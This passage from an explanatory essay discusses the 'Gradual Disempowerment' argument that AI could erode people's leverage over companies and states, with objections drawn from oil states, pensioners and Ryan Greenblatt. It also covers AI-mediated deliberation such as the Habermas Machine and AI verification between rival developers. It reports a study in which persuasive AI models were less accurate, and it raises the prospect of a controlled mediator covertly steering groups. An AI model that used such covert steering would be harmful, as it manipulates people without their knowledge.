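*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes a slower failure that doesn't require any AI to rebel or conspire. It argues that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, but also because they have needed people to take part. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This dependence gives people leverage, as when workers strike and a factory has to stop production.

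AI could remove the need for people's work one task at a time. A company that replaces its accountants with a cheaper AI gains an advantage, so its competitors do the same. Eventually the government gets most of its revenue from companies that employ hardly anyone, and it uses AI in its offices and its army. It then has less to lose by ignoring its citizens. People would still have votes and property, but their ability to defend these has depended partly on being needed.

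Kulveit and colleagues argue that the losses would reinforce one another. If companies stop depending on workers, they can spend their money on influencing politicians. If the state stops depending on voters, it has less reason to restrain the companies. If AI systems produce most of the news and entertainment, they affect what people think about both the companies and the state. Someone who noticed the problem and refused to use AI would lose a job or a market to someone who did use it, so the process is a social dilemma.

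Countries that depend on oil are an imperfect test, since their governments can do without much of their people's work. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive for at least some decades after the need for people's labour has gone, though even an oil state needs people for its army and hospitals.

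Pensioners are another awkward case for the theory. They do little paid work in most rich democracies, but they vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. People can evidently keep political power when the economy doesn't need their work. But these states still depend on other people's work, and no one knows what would happen to voting rights if nobody's work were needed.

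Critics also question whether this could happen if alignment had succeeded. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that it is plausible if developers can align each AI with its designers' intentions at little extra cost, because people would then have excellent advisers who could warn them that they were losing control and help them prevent it. Greenblatt worries more that a few people would use AI to seize power. The objection is strong where people fail because they don't see what is happening, but weaker where they see it and still can't afford to stop, like the owners of the two fishing companies, who also had excellent advisers. Greenblatt would presumably reply that the advisers should then help people to organise.

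### AI that helps people agree

Researchers have begun to test whether AI can help people agree. In October 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Michael Henry Tessler and Michiel Bakker reported in *Science* on the Habermas Machine, an AI system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people could reach agreement through fair discussion. The study involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

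Each person first wrote an opinion in private. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might support, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule then combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members criticised this statement, and the system used their criticisms to improve it.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the process. The system's revised statements gave particular weight to the dissenters' criticisms rather than simply siding with the majority.

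The Habermas Machine avoids some of the difficulties that Arrow's theorem raises. In the theorem, voters rank a fixed list of options, but the Habermas Machine can write new ones and only has to find one that everyone accepts.

But the participants were only agreeing on a statement, and nobody had to pay a tax or give up a right as a result. Agreement usually gets harder when people have to make sacrifices like these. The system also didn't check facts, so a group could unite around a false statement.

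In a larger exercise early in 2025, local leaders in Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents what they wanted for the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part, proposing about 4,000 ideas and voting on them more than a million times. AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped sort and summarise the results. On well over 2,000 of the ideas, at least 80% of those voting agreed. Knowing this may be useful to people who assume that their neighbours disagree with them about everything, much as respondents to the climate survey would have benefited from knowing how many others were willing to pay. But voters didn't have to choose between ideas that competed for the same money.

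A system that can find words people accept can probably also find words that change their minds. In December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A government or company that controlled a mediator could use it to lead a group towards a view the members believed they had reached on their own, and their satisfaction with the result wouldn't reveal this.

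Agreement of this kind should help most with assurance problems, in which people mainly need to find out that others are willing and settle on a plan. Social dilemmas also need monitoring, which AI can make easier. Climate TRACE, a coalition of non-profit groups and researchers, uses satellite images and machine learning to estimate the emissions of individual power stations and factories, including in countries whose governments would rather not report them.

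AI developers already agree on most of what a joint statement would say. Amodei and Altman both say that the race is too fast and that shared rules should slow it, so a mediator would have little to add. But developers lack a way to check one another without revealing their secrets. An AI could read a company's training code and data, report only whether the company had stayed within an agreed limit, and then erase its record of everything else. Rivals who don't trust each other would first have to agree on whose model to use and how to tell whether it was honest.
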